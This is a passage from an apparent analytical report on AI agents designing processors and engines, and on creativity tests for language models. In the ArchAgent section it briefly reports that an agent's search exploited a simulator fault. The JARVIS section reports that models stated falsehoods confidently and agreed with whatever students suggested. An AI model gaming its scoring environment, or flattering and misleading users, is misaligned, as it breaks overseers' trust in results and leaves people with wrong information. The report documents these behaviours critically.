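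This is new logic, not just a change of settings, but it is a small step from known designs and affects only one part of one cache. Gupta and colleagues then let the agent change only 13 numbers in the SPEC policy, separately for each program. In under eight days, this gained another 1.5 per cent, more than the new mechanisms had. Each set of numbers suits only one program, however, so a working chip would have to switch between sets. Pelleriti and colleagues found tuning similarly powerful in mathematical problems.

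Slow simulation limited the search. A single-core test of a billion instructions can take over 12 hours, and some multi-core tests take two to four days, because the ChampSim simulator itself runs on only one core. At 12 hours per round of scores, an 18-day search would complete 36 rounds. Gupta and colleagues shortened the runs to an hour or less, which allows up to 432 rounds, and kept the long runs for checking the best policies. Some results from the short runs did not hold in the long ones.

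Gupta and colleagues estimate that the agent worked three to five times faster than people, based on how long the creators of earlier policies remembered spending on development. The final tests used longer stretches of the same programs the agent had used to develop its policies, so they don't show how the policies would perform on unfamiliar programs. The agent's search once exploited a fault in the simulator, and the researchers checked the final designs by hand. Nobody has turned the policies into circuits, and ChampSim can't estimate how much space or power they would need.

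### March: a processor from 219 words

Verkor's VerCore tested an AI agent's ability to implement a processor rather than invent its architecture. The architecture was a textbook one, and the agent, Design Conductor, had to do every step after that.

Humans gave the agent a 219-word specification for a processor that runs a basic version of RISC-V, an instruction set that is free to use. The processor had to have a five-stage pipeline, which works like an assembly line with stages that fetch an instruction, decode it, execute it, read or write memory if necessary, and store the result. The targets were a clock speed of 1.6 gigahertz, at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the highest score the agent could get on CoreMark, a small standard benchmark. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, free chip layout tools, and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

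The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, and then wrote and tested each module. It then debugged the design much as engineers do, by running test programs on both the design and Spike and comparing every value they stored. In one run the third value was wrong. The agent traced the fault to a jump, an instruction that sends the program to a different place. By the time a pipeline acts on a jump, it has already fetched the instructions that come after the jump, and it must discard them. The agent's design did not discard them, so one of them overwrote a register.

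After 12 hours, the agent had laid out several versions of the processor, ready for manufacturing. The best ran at 1.48 gigahertz, below the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark, which Krishna and colleagues compare with a low-end Intel laptop chip from around 2011. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* called the design comparatively simple and said the agent used many tens of billions of tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes).

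None of the design was new. The agent worked out for itself how to lose only one tick at a jump, and laid out a two-tick version for comparison, but Krishna and colleagues point out that a well-known processor design called MIPS had already used this solution. The agent may also have drawn on existing designs. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor's follow-up paper, acknowledges that free RISC-V designs may have been in the training data of the models the agent uses. Nobody has fabricated VerCore, and its layout follows ASAP7, an imitation of a 7-nanometre process that universities use for research and no factory runs.

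Most of the weaknesses Krishna and colleagues list are in architectural judgment. When the design ran too slowly, the agent tried to rebuild the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. It sometimes read circuit code as if it were ordinary software, and once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter critical path. The specification also had to be exact. Without the line about 1.5 ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide such systems.

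Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes a similar processor that one unaffiliated researcher produced soon afterwards with a single workstation and an ordinary consumer subscription to a language model. By May, a new version of Verkor's agent had spent 80 hours building an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the working memory of language models. That design can't simply have come from an open RISC-V core, though people again chose what to build.

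### August: a chip for running AI models

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, took the same approach further. It raised $24 million in June 2026 to design custom chips for other companies, in competition with Broadcom and Marvell (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*), so its published results also serve as advertising.

The company's first demonstration was Redwood, an accelerator that runs AI models in robots, drones and other devices with limited power. *Redwood* (2026) reports that two human architects wrote a high-level specification and an AI system then generated everything else in under two weeks without human help. That included the circuit description, the tests, formal proofs that the circuits behave as specified, and the software that runs on the chip. When the architects changed the specification, the system could usually regenerate,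 recheck and redeploy the hardware within 48 hours.

A small version of Redwood runs language models with billions of parameters on an FPGA, the kind of reprogrammable chip that Thompson used, at a clock speed of 250 megahertz. This is better evidence than a simulation that the design works, because a chip with a serious fault in its arithmetic would produce nonsense. Architect Labs says that the first version it loaded onto the FPGA had no bugs.

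The evidence for Redwood's performance is weaker. The company estimates that if Samsung made the chip on its 8-nanometre process, it would deliver 3.4 times as much performance per watt as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano. That estimate compares a measured figure for the Jetson with a projection from Redwood's reprogrammable version. The analyst Jon Peddie wrote in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that the project "remains a prototype and a projection".

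The company also reports that its tests covered at least 95 per cent of every block. Coverage measures how much of the code, and how many of the listed situations, the tests exercised, so it can't reveal a situation missing from the list. The same AI system wrote both the chip design and the tests, so if it misread the specification, both could contain the same mistake.

Together, VerCore and Redwood show agents doing most of what a large engineering team does after the architects have finished, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could replace the architects.

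### November: a processor without the usual instructions

Architect Labs announced Frostbite on 18 November. *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose processor whose instruction set, circuits and layout all came from AI agents. The design is based on interaction nets, a mathematical model of computing from 1990 that works very differently from the processors in today's computers.

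In most programs, any part can read or change any variable, so the processor has to check for dependencies between instructions as the program runs. This takes circuitry and power. If the processor has several cores, it also has to keep their copies of shared data consistent.

An interaction net has no shared data. A program is a set of nodes joined by wires, and it runs by replacing pairs of connected nodes according to fixed rules. Adding two numbers shows how this works. Write 2 as S–S–Z, where each S means "one more than" and Z means zero. An Add node has three wires, one to the first number, one to the second and one for the answer. It needs two rules:

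- When Add meets an S, the S moves to the answer wire and Add moves on to the next node of the first number.
- When Add meets Z, both disappear and the answer wire connects to the second number.

To work out 2 + 1, Add meets an S twice and then meets Z. Three replacements leave S–S–S–Z, which is 3.

Each node has one connection point called its principal port, and two nodes can react only if their principal ports are joined. A node can therefore never belong to two reacting pairs at once, so pairs that are ready can react in any order, or at the same time, without changing the answer. In (2 + 1) + (1 + 1), the two additions in brackets can run side by side, and no hardware has to check whether they interfere. The drawback is that each value can be used only once, so a program that needs a number twice has to copy it.

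The method also works beyond arithmetic. *A better model of computation for digital physics?* (2017) explains that a very small set of node types, called interaction combinators, can carry out any computation. Architect Labs gives the example of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. The net needs 3,183 replacements, but the longest chain that must happen in order is only 262, so on average about 12 replacements can happen at each step without the programmer arranging it.

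People chose 25 small programs that Frostbite should run well, including sorting, encryption and image processing. They let the agents tune the design on ten of them and held back the other 15 until the final evaluation. The agents read research papers, compared ideas in simple Python models, settled on interaction nets and wrote a 141-page description of the chip. After the agents had produced the first circuits, the company deleted that document because many of the estimates in it were badly wrong. Swarms of agents then proposed changes and tested them on a fast software model of the chip. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* that the agents considered 58 ideas and kept 37.

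The agents' first attempt at architecture went wrong in a similar way to VerCore's, where the agent also learned the drawbacks of its choices only when it saw real timing results. In both cases, the agents fixed the problem by building the design, measuring it and trying again. Human architects do this too, but a team that needs months for each circuit can't do it often.

The chip consists of small processing tiles. An idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour or, if there is none to take, switches off. This surprised the company, and according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), nobody had asked for it. Software has long shared out work in a similar way, but the agents found a use for the idea in this chip.

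#### The 4.59 figure

Architect Labs reports that Frostbite delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core. The figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the 25 results together and takes the 25th root, so that one spectacular result can't dominate. The gain was 6.02 times on the ten programs used for tuning and 3.83 times on the 15 held back, which gives

(6.02^10 × 3.83^15)^(1/25) ≈ 4.59

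*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) gives a lead of 3.83 on the programs without AI tuning, and this is the number to use. It is about a third smaller than the lead on programs the agents had seen, which suggests some overfitting. The company also later added five more practical programs to the held-out set, and these may be harder for this type of chip, which could explain part of the drop. Even so, a lead of 3.83 on a held-out test is much better evidence of a general improvement than ArchAgent's results, which had no held-out programs.

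The core that Frostbite beat is less impressive. Architect Labs calls it modern and superscalar, meaning that it can start more than one instruction per tick, but it starts at most two, always in program order. TechSpot compares it with the small cores that phones use for background tasks. Architect Labs won't name it, for legal reasons. The rival is a fair match in size, since a block of four Frostbite tiles with its cache takes up 0.792 square millimetres against 0.895 for the rival, but a server processor would be much harder to beat on speed.

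The test programs were also small, some of them 64 times smaller than the published versions. Interaction nets save power partly by keeping data in small memories beside the circuits that use it. Small programs fit in those memories, but a large database might not, so the lead could narrow further on real work.

The chip has not been manufactured. Its power figures come from models, and Faisal reports that the company expects to need several rounds of fabrication to match them with real silicon. Layout alone lowered the clock speed from an estimated 800 megahertz to 500. Software for Intel, AMD or Arm processors won't run on Frostbite, and programmers have to use Vine, a language from a start-up called Tendrils Compute.

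Whether Frostbite counts as novel engineering design depends on how much credit goes to the source of its idea. The agents took the principle from interaction nets, a 36-year-old branch of mathematics, and people had also connected these nets to hardware. Tendrils has published an essay on why the two suit each other, which Architect Labs recommends. But adjusting the variables of a conventional processor can't produce a complete processor that computes by rewriting a net, with no ordinary sequence of instructions. Frostbite is therefore closer to Boden's transformation than the antennas or Princeton's radio chips are, because their makers had fixed the space of designs in advance. Whittle did not discover the gas turbine either, and his achievement with the turbojet was to make it into an aircraft engine that worked. Frostbite has not yet been shown to work in that sense.

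### Which came first

The four projects cover different stages.

| Stage | ArchAgent, February | VerCore, March | Redwood, August | Frostbite, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Agent, for one cache rule | People, in outline | People | Agents, for goals people set |
| Circuit description | None | Agent | AI system | Agents |
| Verification | Simulator only | Agent | AI system | Agents |
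| Layout | None | Agent, for a research process | Projection only | Agents |
| Fabrication | None | None | None, but runs on reprogrammable hardware | None |

AI agents managed routine implementation of whole processors before novel design. The VerCore paper came out in March, eight months before Frostbite in November. *Design Conductor 2.0* dates the abilities of the agent that built VerCore to about December 2025, which makes the gap eleven months. At Architect Labs, Frostbite came twelve weeks after Redwood.

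AI agents designed new processor components no later than they built complete processors. ArchAgent's new cache rules appeared a few weeks before VerCore, and the work behind both dates from around the end of 2025. AlphaEvolve had already changed an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. An agent could improve one rule as soon as it had a simulator to score the changes, even if it couldn't build a complete processor, so the size of the task mattered at least as much as whether it was creative.

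These are publication dates, and companies choose what to attempt first. A start-up that hopes to sell chip design has good reason to begin by implementing other people's specifications, because customers already pay for that. The gap of eight to eleven months may therefore overstate the difference in difficulty. It is also much shorter than the long pause Frey and Osborne expected between their two waves, if one counts from the first complete implementation by an agent instead of from the layout software of earlier decades.

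Several groups have now shown that agents can implement a processor. In October, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) reported agents that wrote and verified progressively better processors and tested them on a reprogrammable chip. A person still set the goals and proposed the main directions, such as letting the processor execute instructions out of order. The evidence that agents can invent an architecture is weaker. It comes from one company and one design, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison because the rival core is unnamed.

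## Jet and rocket engines designed with AI

No factory has yet made any of the processors that agents designed in 2026, but people have built and fired several engines that AI or other design software helped to shape. Firing an engine is a harder test than simulating one. A simulation can predict how gas flows and metal heats up, but engineers learn whether an engine starts, holds together and produces thrust only by running it on a test stand.

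### The JARVIS Challenge

In spring 2026, MIT asked undergraduates to build a small jet engine with AI as their main engineering partner. *Can AI build a jet engine?*, by MIT's aeronautics department (AeroAstro), describes the contest, called the JARVIS Challenge (Jet-engine AI Research and Validation Intensive Sprint). Thirty-one students entered in seven teams, which ranged from all first-years to mostly final-year students. Many entrants had never seen the inside of a gas turbine.

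The specification required 50 to 100 pounds of thrust, Jet-A (ordinary airliner fuel), five 60-second runs and a single spool (one shaft joining the turbine to the compressor it drives). A stationary engine's thrust is roughly the mass of air it moves each second times the speed of its exhaust. At 400 metres per second, for example, 100 pounds of thrust (445 newtons) takes about 1.1 kilograms of air a second. Engineers have built engines of this type for decades, so the contest tested whether students with AI could design a known machine, not whether AI could invent a new one.

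Sponsors paid for almost unlimited use of the leading language models through Parley, an MIT platform that also showed the organisers every prompt and its cost. The students also had MIT's workshops, outside suppliers and professional design software. Professors and teaching assistants oversaw safety, reviewed progress each week and gave hints. For example, Zolti Spakovszky, who directs the MIT Gas Turbine Laboratory, might ask a team after its presentation whether it knew what a rabbet fit was. A rabbet fit is a shallow step cut into one part so that the next part seats on the same axis, and a team that looked it up would learn how to keep its rotor centred.

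One team withdrew in the first week. The others used AI to summarise textbooks, learn the design software, find references and compare possible layouts, and one team set up an agent as its project manager. AI became much less useful in the second week, when they had to draw exact parts and order them. It slowed the students down because it stated falsehoods confidently, tended to agree with whatever they suggested, and had a poor grasp of physics.

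Three teams reached the final. Fast and Fractured, whose members had never worked on gas turbines before, relied heavily on AI to compare architectures. It was the only team whose small test combustor, the chamber where the fuel burns, lit at the first attempt. The combustor reached full power and then burned steadily on Jet-A alone. Suppliers delayed the team's full engine week after week, and when the team fired it, the rotor rubbed against the casing and seized. The 811 Crew, which had resisted using AI throughout, won with an engine that started, switched to Jet-A and produced net thrust. Some of its members had taken courses on gas turbine design, and others knew the software or were good at making things.

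Getting a working engine took longer than the four weeks in the contest's rules. According to a caption in MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026), the teams used those weeks to design an engine and to build and test a small combustor, and the two full engine tests were complete by the end of May. MIT AeroAstro doesn't say how much thrust the winning engine produced or whether it completed the five runs.

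### What the contest can and cannot show

The contest had no control group of similar students working without AI, so nobody knows how long these students would have taken without it. That leaves the organisers' main claim unsupported. Spakovszky said that AI "can substantially accelerate safety-critical hardware engineering", and MIT AeroAstro raises the prospect of cutting development from years to weeks. But a small engine that has to run for five minutes in total is a much easier project than an airliner engine.

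The result doesn't show that AI is a handicap either. The winners used it least, but they also knew the most about turbines, and either fact could explain why they won. Only two engines ran, so one badly fitted bearing could have changed the outcome. Zachary Cordero, another of the professors, said that performance correlated strongly with year in school, while younger students used Parley more often and more cleverly. A simple comparison of heavy and light users would therefore make AI look worse than it is. A fairer experiment would pair teams of similar experience and randomly give one team in each pair the models.

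Using AI, a team with no gas turbine experience developed a combustor that lit the first time and an engine that reached the test stand. This shows that such a team can get this far with AI, but without a control group it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

Elizabeth Tupaj of the 811 Crew said that AI is good at finding and organising information but "can't do design", and that a design becomes unreliable once the engineer no longer understands it and the AI is in charge. She limited this to AI's capabilities at the time, and stronger models have come out since. Her team had also tried AI the least. John Zhang, a teaching assistant, noticed that students who got poor answers early on formed a lasting opinion of AI and stopped asking it questions.

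The professors were more optimistic, though they disagreed with Tupaj less than the quotations suggest. Masha Folk called the first combustor test proof that engineers can work dramatically faster, a claim that goes beyond the evidence. Andreea Bobu said the fastest team was experienced and relied heavily on AI, while the winners' scepticism slowed them down. She presumably meant Fast and Fractured, whose members were older students but new to turbines. Bobu thought the best results would come from people who are eager to use the tool and know enough to stay in charge of it. Tupaj would probably agree that they need that knowledge.

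They differ mainly over what counts as design. AI helped the students choose a concept for the layout but did poorly on detailed geometry. Most people would have expected the opposite, because choosing a concept sounds more creative than drawing a part to fit. But the students were choosing among layouts that textbooks already describe, and language models are trained on textbooks. Drawing a rotor that stays clear of its casing when it is hot and spinning requires keeping track of exact distances in three dimensions, and the ability to write plausible sentences doesn't help with that.

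### Noyron's coded rules

The aerospace engineer Josefine Lissner and the entrepreneur Lin Kayser founded the Dubai company LEAP 71 in 2023. Its program Noyron generates rocket engine designs from rules that engineers wrote, rather than with a language model. The rules cover physics, the logic of engine design and manufacturing limits, such as how steeply a 3D printer can build an overhang.

LEAP 71 sells engines and has not published Noyron's rules, but a textbook formula shows the kind of calculation such a program can contain:

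thrust = C × p × A

Here p is the pressure in the combustion chamber, A is the area of the throat (the narrowest point, through which the gas escapes) and C is a factor of about 1.5 for an ordinary nozzle at sea level. An engine with 20 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust, enough to lift two tonnes, and a chamber pressure of 50 bar needs a throat of

20,000 / (1.5 × 5,000,000) = 0.0027 square metres

which is a circle about 5.8 centimetres across. For 200 kN at the same pressure the circle is 18 centimetres across. A change to the throat changes the chamber, the cooling channels and the wall around them. A person working by hand would have to redraw all of these, while a program with a rule for each can recompute them.

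A learned model is trained on examples. The London start-up PhysicsX, for instance, trained its model LGM-Aero on tens of thousands of simulations of generic shapes, according to Aviation Week's *Physics-Based AI Promises To Accelerate Aerospace Design Optimization*. LGM-Aero is a surrogate model like the one behind the Princeton group's radio chips, but it predicts airflow and stress. It can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, but it may be badly wrong about shapes unlike those in its training data, and no single line of it explains an answer. Noyron contains only rules that people have written down. If an engine runs too hot, the engineers look for the faulty rule and correct it, and the correction applies to every later engine.

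In an interview with 3D ADEPT Media, Kayser emphasized determinism most, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. ChatGPT may answer the same question differently each time, and Kayser said nobody would want to fly on an aircraft designed that way. But two human engineers with the same specification also produce different aircraft, and people fly on them because other people have checked and tested the designs. A deterministic program with a wrong rule will produce the same bad engine every time. The better argument for Noyron is that every wall thickness can be traced to a line of code that somebody wrote and can defend, which will matter to whoever has to sign off on the engine.

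LEAP 71 presents Noyron as AI that designs without human intervention. Engineers don't touch up the finished shape, but they decide what to ask for and write the rules. Before Noyron could produce its first aerospike, an unusual type of engine, Lissner's team had to extend its physics to cover one. By the definition Autor, Levy and Murnane used in 2003, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. So Noyron is awkward evidence against the old forecasts, because it shows that people can turn much of rocket engine design into routine work by writing down what experienced engineers know. Kayser made a similar point to 3D ADEPT Media: "We're simply automating a slow, repetitive process".

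### Noyron's engines on the test stand

An ordinary rocket nozzle is bell-shaped, and its length suits only one outside air pressure, so a rocket loses efficiency as it climbs through thinner air. An aerospike has a ring-shaped combustion chamber with a spike in the middle. The exhaust runs down the spike and the surrounding air acts as the outer wall, so the jet adjusts to the altitude. The spike is hard to cool because gas at up to 3,500°C surrounds it. The idea is old, and Rocketdyne built an aerospike for the X-33 spaceplane project, but no aerospike has flown to space.

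All the engines below burn their fuel with liquid oxygen.

| Date | Engine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 5 kN, kerosene | Worked first time, including a long burn |
| December 2024 | 5 kN aerospike, kerosene, and three bell-nozzle engines | All four fired within four days; the aerospike ran hotter than intended |
| Around the end of 2025 | 20 kN bell nozzle, methane | Steady thrust, with combustion efficiency above 93% |
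| Around the end of 2025 | 20 kN aerospike, methane | Reached its full pressure of 50 bar, but managed only one burn |
| March 2026 | 200 kN aerospike, methane | Printed; still awaiting its first test on 12 October |

AEL's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71*, a notice from the company that runs the British test site, confirms the first firing. Details of the later firings come from LEAP 71. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines* reports that both 20 kN engines went from specification to first firing in under three weeks, and that LEAP 71 had fired a new engine about every four weeks for 18 months. That makes roughly 20 engines. Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media that each one worked, which overstates the success of the methane aerospike, because start-up problems limited it to a single burn.

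The firings are a stricter test of Noyron than most of the computer-search cases had, because each new type of engine tests the rules on something they were not adjusted to fit. The results so far are good but uneven. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine* reports that the first engine stayed at around 140°C, cooler than the company expected. LEAP 71 updated its heat calculations and then built a very different engine, the aerospike, because it would have learned less from another similar one. Liquid oxygen flows down inside the aerospike's spike and back up through tiny channels under its surface, while kerosene cools the outer wall. The engine worked at the first attempt, which surprised the company, but it ran too hot. Measured temperatures and pressures in the 20 kN tests were within the expected ranges.

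Noyron has made new shapes for engines that work on known principles. These shapes would count as novel design in form if their details are as new as Lissner says. She called "virtually everything" on the first aerospike novel and untested. The harder parts of a rocket engine are still to come. The 200 kN aerospike and a planned 2,000 kN bell-nozzle engine are meant to be complete propulsion systems, including the fast-spinning pumps that force propellant into the chamber. In an announcement published by Zawya, Kayser said this machinery is the hardest to turn from a computer model into hardware, because of its seals, metal fatigue and the stresses of starting and stopping. Rotating parts also ended Fast and Fractured's run at MIT.

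### GE's ramjet layout

GE Aerospace (2026), one of the world's largest makers of aircraft engines, announced in May that its researchers had built a generative AI app that lays out a hypersonic ramjet in seconds. The company said the app can produce hundreds of designs in that time, while engineers need weeks or months for an early study. The app considers several flight conditions at once, and the layout met all the requirements.

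A ramjet has no compressor. The aircraft flies so fast that the air compresses itself as it slows down in the inlet. GE's version is dual-mode, which means that fuel burns in air moving slower than sound at lower flight speeds and in supersonic air at higher ones. The second mode exists because slowing the air down heats it, according to

T₀ = T × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

where T is the temperature of the outside air in kelvin, M is the flight speed as a multiple of the speed of sound and T₀ is the temperature if the air comes to a stop. At Mach 5 and 220 kelvin (−53°C), T₀ is 1,320 kelvin, or more than 1,000°C, before any fuel burns.

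A preliminary layout fixes the main shapes and sizes. Engineers still have to design the fuel injectors and cooling passages, choose metals that can survive the heat, and work out how to keep a flame burning in air that crosses the engine in about a thousandth of a second. The parts then have to be made, and the engine has to be tested on the ground and eventually in flight. GE hasn't reported building any hardware from the layout, and it doesn't explain in its announcement how the app works or how the researchers checked the requirements. The trade magazine Military + Aerospace Electronics called the work a proof-of-concept study, which is a fair description.

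GE Aerospace took a different dual-mode ramjet from concept to test in under 11 months, finishing in 2024. If the early study took two of those months, using the app to cut it to seconds would have saved about 18 per cent of the time. The app may improve quality more than speed, since engineers who can compare hundreds of layouts may start from a better one. GE is also extending the app to RISE, a programme with the French company Safran to develop technology for future airliner engines. CFM International's *Open Fan Advances Toward Flight Test Demonstration* (2026) reports about 500 test campaigns on RISE in five years, and a faster first layout does not replace any of those tests.

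### Manufacture set the pace

Spakovszky's clearest finding from the JARVIS Challenge was that manufacturing, not design or analysis, limited the teams' speed. AI searches turned up suppliers who had never dealt with the students and weren't interested in their rush orders. The suppliers who delivered were mostly people the teams already knew.

LEAP 71's largest engine has also waited far longer for a test than it took to design and print. The company says that Noyron produces a design in seconds or minutes. According to Aspire Space (2026), the rocket company that plans to use the engine, a Shanghai firm then printed it in 289 hours, or 12 days, as a single piece of nickel alloy a metre tall. The print was complete by 14 March. Aspire aimed to fire the engine for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, but Marín (2026), in *Oryx, el cohete reutilizable de Aspire Space*, wrote on 12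 October that the test was still to come and that the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan was one possible location. By then, about seven months had passed since the engine was printed.

LEAP 71 moved much faster with its small engines, partly because it prints each one in a single piece and has regular partners for printing, cleaning and heat treatment. It also started hiring a test stand itself after customers' test schedules kept slipping. A student team that must order separate parts from unfamiliar suppliers lacks these advantages, however good its AI is.

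Slow manufacturing also makes it hard to tell how good a design was. Fast and Fractured's rotor may have seized because the gap in the drawings was too small, because a part was slightly off-centre, or because of a mistake in assembly, and MIT AeroAstro doesn't say which. The students could have found out with a second rotor, but they got only one try. Even LEAP 71, which is unusually fast, made only about 20 engines in a year and a half, while evolutionary coding agents go through hundreds or thousands of failed attempts before finding a good algorithm.

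## Tests of machine creativity and what they measure

Building and firing an engine takes months and tests only one design. Psychologists have long scored human creativity with tests that take minutes and need no hardware, and researchers now give the same tests to language models. Many claims that AI has become more creative than people rest on these scores. The scores would be a quick way to estimate how soon AI will master novel engineering design, but only if they correlate with the ability to invent something that works.

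### How researchers score creativity

In the alternative uses task, a person has a few minutes to list uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Scorers count the answers (fluency) and the kinds of answer (flexibility), and judge how unusual the answers are (originality). Doorstop, paperweight and bookend score three for fluency but arguably only one for flexibility, because in each case the brick holds something in place. In the 1960s the American psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance built a longer test from similar tasks, some verbal and some done by drawing.

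Human scoring is slow, so researchers have trained language models to do it. The scores from one such model, OCSAI, correlate at 0.81 with those of human raters, according to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026). The square of that correlation, 0.66, is the share of variation the two sets of scores have in common, so OCSAI's scores don't account for about a third of the variation in human ratings.

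The divergent association task needs no judge. A person, or a language model, writes ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and a program measures how far apart they are. It looks up each word in a table such as GloVe, which stores a word as a list of numbers reflecting the words that tend to appear near it in ordinary text. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, gives the score as

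score = 1 − average similarity of all pairs of words

The similarity of words a and b is (a · b) / (|a| × |b|), where a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and |a| is the length of a. Real lists have dozens or hundreds of numbers, but three invented ones per word are enough to show the arithmetic:

- cat = (4, 0, 3)
- dog = (3, 0, 4)
- piston = (0, 4, 3)

Each list has length 5, since 4² + 3² = 5². Cat and dog have a similarity of (4×3 + 0×0 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96. The similarity is 0.36 for cat and piston and 0.48 for dog and piston. The average is 0.60, and the score is 1 minus the average, or 0.40. If lullaby, at (0, −3, 4), replaces dog, its similarity is 0.48 with cat and 0 with piston, so the average drops to 0.28 and the score rises to 0.72. The calculation is the same for ten nouns, which make 45 pairs.

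The usual way to judge product ideas goes back to the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who had several people with experience in a field rate the same work independently and trusted the ratings if they agreed. In *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025), five professional designers rated 40 concepts from 1 to 7 on novelty, feasibility, usability, range of functions and cost. It took them about 30 minutes, or nine seconds per rating. That is too little time to work out whether a hinge will last, so a feasibility rating of this kind records a first impression.

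In 2003 the mechanical engineer Jami Shah and two colleagues proposed four measures specifically for engineering concepts:

- **Quantity** is the number of concepts.
- **Novelty** is rarity. If T concepts deal with some function and C of them do it the same way, each of those scores 10 × (T − C) / T. When 16 of 20 designs cool a motor with a fan, each fan scores 2, and a single design that uses an evaporating liquid scores 9.5.
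- **Variety** is how much the concepts differ. A difference in physical principle counts for 10, in working principle for 6, in the form of the parts for 3 and in details for 1.
- **Quality** is how well a concept meets the specification, which engineers can estimate by calculation.

The variety weights distinguish a new principle from a new shape, which the psychologists' tests can't do. But the novelty score only compares concepts within one batch, whereas a novel engineering design has to be new to engineers in general. If nobody else in a class of students has heard of heat pipes, a heat pipe scores 9.5, even though laptop makers have used them for decades.

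### People against language models

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) reports that models have sometimes matched or beaten the average person on the alternative uses task. But many such comparisons used small human samples, and some used a single task from the Torrance test.

The largest comparison, by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026), used the ten-noun test to compare several language models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher on average than the people did. But the news site Silicon Canals reports that the most creative half of the people had a higher average than any of the models, and that the top quarter and top tenth scored higher still.

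The top half's lead is less impressive than it sounds, because selecting people by their scores automatically raises their average. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half of any group averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the whole group. The finding therefore means that no model's average was more than about 0.8 standard deviations above the average person's. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Is that AI platform more creative than you?* explains that the researchers also had each model do the task repeatedly. The best half of a model's lists would beat that model's average too.

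In the same study, the best people also beat the models at creative writing, especially at poems and plot summaries, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. GPT-4 Turbo, a later and cheaper version of GPT-4, did much worse than the original. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the drop shows that a newer model doesn't always score higher.

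*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) repeated the ten-noun test with models that were state of the art at the time. The models scored lower than two baselines that have no creative ability. This is plausible because a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would get mostly unrelated words. The test measures how unrelated the words are, not whether they are useful for anything, so beating the average person on it is a modest achievement.

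Nakajima and colleagues designed a replacement test in which the words must also suit a given context. Smaller model families often scored as the most creative on it, while advanced families gave more fitting but less novel answers. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful and well behaved makes their answers more fitting and less novel. CORDIS reports a different guess about GPT-4 Turbo, that its makers may have given up some creativity for speed and low cost.

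Comparisons of whole ideas are closer to invention. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and review both human ideas and an AI agent's, without knowing which were which. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel, a statistically significant difference, and as slightly less feasible.

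In 2023, researchers at the Wharton School and Cornell compared product ideas from students and GPT-4. The students had proposed 200 products that college students might buy for under $50. GPT-4 then proposed another 200, half of them after seeing examples of good ideas. People in an online panel rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average purchase probability was about 40 per cent for the students' ideas, 47 per cent for GPT-4's ideas without examples, and 49 per cent for those with examples. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 ideas with the highest purchase probability. But its ideas did not score higher on novelty, and the study did not require anyone to make or buy the products.

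*Using ChatGPT to refine draft conceptual schemata in supply-driven design* (2025), a paper on database design, summarises an experiment that compared a language model's engineering design concepts with concepts crowdsourced from people. On average, the crowd's concepts were more innovative and the model's were more practical. When the researchers showed the model a few example solutions, its concepts became more like the crowd's.

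In these studies, AI beat experts on novelty in research but lost to a crowd in engineering. The models, judges and tasks all differed, and no study has varied only one of them. The difference in tasks may explain most of the gap. A research idea often applies a known method to a known problem, and a program trained on thousands of papers can produce many such pairs. A physical product is constrained by weight, cost and the size of a hand, which limits how unusual a sensible design can be.

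### Better ideas that resemble each other

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories. Some worked unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories written without AI.

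In 2025, a group at Wharton found the same effect in product ideas. In one task, people had to invent a toy from a few household objects, including a brick and a fan. Nine of the ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

This matters more for invention than for a single story, because a search loop lives off variety. Suppose each idea has a 1 in 50 chance of working. With 100 unrelated ideas, the chance that at least one works is

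1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent

If the 100 ideas are only ten ideas, each worded ten ways, the chance is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. The average quality of the ideas is the same in both cases, so average ratings alone would not show the difference, but Shah's variety measure would.

Engineers can partly overcome this lack of variety. AlphaEvolve keeps separate populations of programs for this reason, and a company can sample from several models or ask for ideas that avoid the obvious ones. The experiments measured the variety people got from ordinary chatbot use, which is less than a model can produce.

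### Whether a high score predicts a working invention

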